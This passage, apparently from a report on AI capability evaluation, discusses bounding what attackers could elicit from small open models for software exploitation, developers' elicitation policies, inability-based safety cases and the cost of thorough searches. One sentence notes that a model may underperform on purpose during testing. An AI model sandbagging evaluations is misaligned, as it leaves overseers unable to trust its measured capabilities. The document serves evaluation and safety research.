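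The rewritten claim is: "An attacker who can spend $10,000 on one training run is unlikely to get a model with up to 3 billion parameters to exploit more than 35% of our test programs before 1 June 2027." It comes with these conditions:

| Condition | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Starting models | any transformer with up to 3 billion total parameters and up to 10^24 FLOP of training compute that the public could download on 1 December 2026 |
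| Data and teachers | up to 50,000 worked solutions from any model on public sale at that date |
| Tools | a debugger and the ability to run code, but no second AI model |
| Effort per program | ten attempts of up to 100,000 tokens each |
| Attacker | skilled in machine learning, with $10,000 for computing and one full training run |
| Recipes tried | 60 combinations of teacher data, number of passes, data order and reinforcement learning |
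| Margin | test error, plus a tenfold gain from new methods |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027 |
| Events that reopen the claim | a better open model of this size, a stronger teacher, a large public set of worked exploits, or any report of a higher score at the same cost |

The 30 runs at the highest budget are just enough to support the claim for an attacker who makes one run, but not for one who could make ten. The evidence also doesn't cover an attacker who can spend $100,000 on a run, since increasing the odds by another factor of 2.6 gives a score of 58%, above the worrying level. The original claim didn't distinguish between these attackers, although many criminal groups could easily spend $100,000.

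### Elicitation and margins in developers' policies

Developers' published policies contain parts of this procedure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation and nine whose policies cover how often to run evaluations.

OpenAI matches its testing effort to the attacker it has in mind. Its testers use the model's strongest settings, the best surrounding software, and a version that almost never refuses. They should also fine-tune the model if the company plans to release the parameters. The framework gives no numerical margin, but OpenAI promises to watch for better elicitation methods and reassess its models when needed. Reasons for a new assessment include releasing a model's parameters and finding that a distilled model is unexpectedly capable.

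OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for models it fine-tunes or distils from one it has judged below its High level, unless it has reason to believe capability has increased significantly. Testers need to take that exception seriously, given how much post-training improved VibeThinker-1.5B's base model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers DeepMind's models, builds in a margin through early warnings. For each critical capability level, Google sets an alert threshold meant to trigger before a model could reach that level between full assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It may also adjust the threshold after a model has triggered it, if the model still seems far from the critical level, so the margin depends on Google's judgement as well as on test scores. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much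 more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and says evaluations should be conservative for this reason. In deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment, Google considers several factors, including the model's size, its origin and its scores on general tests.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with general requirements to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence.

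On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) also admits that some tests in the first year left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". It cites a team that improved results on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times by giving the model tools and letting it reason in writing. A tester could aim to put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than any likely attacker, but the paper calls this probably too conservative and a poor use of safety effort. That judgment is harder to accept for an openly released model, which nobody can withdraw.

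Sometimes the honest result is that the tests can't settle the question. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its highest level of danger, Critical, for a forthcoming model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September after more testing, concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had treated the lack of proof in early August as evidence that Astra couldn't do this, the later findings would have contradicted it within a month.

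In May, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Safety cases that argue from inability

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a bound so that others can check it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three parts: a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It cites a template in this format for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Arthur Goemans wrote the template with colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

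In the invented example, the claim might be that an attacker with $10,000 can't turn a small model into a useful tool for attacks. The evidence is a best score of 12%. To support the claim with this score, the evaluator has to argue that the test programs are no harder to exploit than real targets, that the search was at least as good as the attacker's would be, and that a tenfold margin is enough for methods nobody has invented yet. A reviewer can then challenge each assumption separately. The assumption about new methods is the hardest to defend, because no test result is direct evidence for or against it.

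Lee and colleagues also explain why such a case has to be updated. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. A company that builds on another developer's model may not control when that model changes. Giving the case an expiry date at least means that someone has to review it again.

### Cost, danger and the lack of proof

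A thorough search costs far more than the attack it is meant to rule out. In the invented example, computing would cost about $340,000, mostly for the 30 full-scale runs. That is 34 times the attacker's budget. At the same ratio, the search would cost $340 million for an attacker with $10 million.

Evaluators can save money by accepting more uncertainty. If they tolerate a 50% chance that the attacker gets lucky, they need only about four runs for each of the attacker's. They can also check cheaply how much results vary between seeds, and do expensive repeats only for recipes whose results vary widely. A public body could do one search for a whole class of open models so that each developer doesn't have to do its own. But nobody is likely to match the richest attackers, so bounds on what they could do will have to depend on forecasts.

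The search may also create the dangerous model it was meant to rule out. Wallace and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping their fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private and publishing only an outline of their methods. They also used harmless proxies for most of their biology tests. An evaluator can stop as soon as a model reaches the worrying score, because the bound has then failed and a more capable model would add little evidence. Secrecy makes a search hard for outsiders to judge, but evaluators can publish the number of runs, training steps and examples without releasing the examples. If even the proxy data would be dangerous to collect, it may be safer to skip the search and assume the class could learn the task.

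Regulators can use a bound even though a failed search never proves that a task is impossible and a model may underperform on purpose. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a particular set of tools, and buyers find the rating useful although every safe can be opened eventually. Similarly, a regulator can use a bound to estimate how much money and skill an attacker would need, and to decide when to check again.

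The objection is more serious when every searcher overlooks the same method. Charton's apparent eight-layer requirement stood for about three years until he and Kempe tried repetition. More seeds with fresh data would probably not have overturned it. Evaluators could at least learn how often this happens by keeping a public record of their bounds, including which ones later recipes exceeded and by how much. They could then base the margin on past errors, whereas the evaluator in the invented example had to guess.
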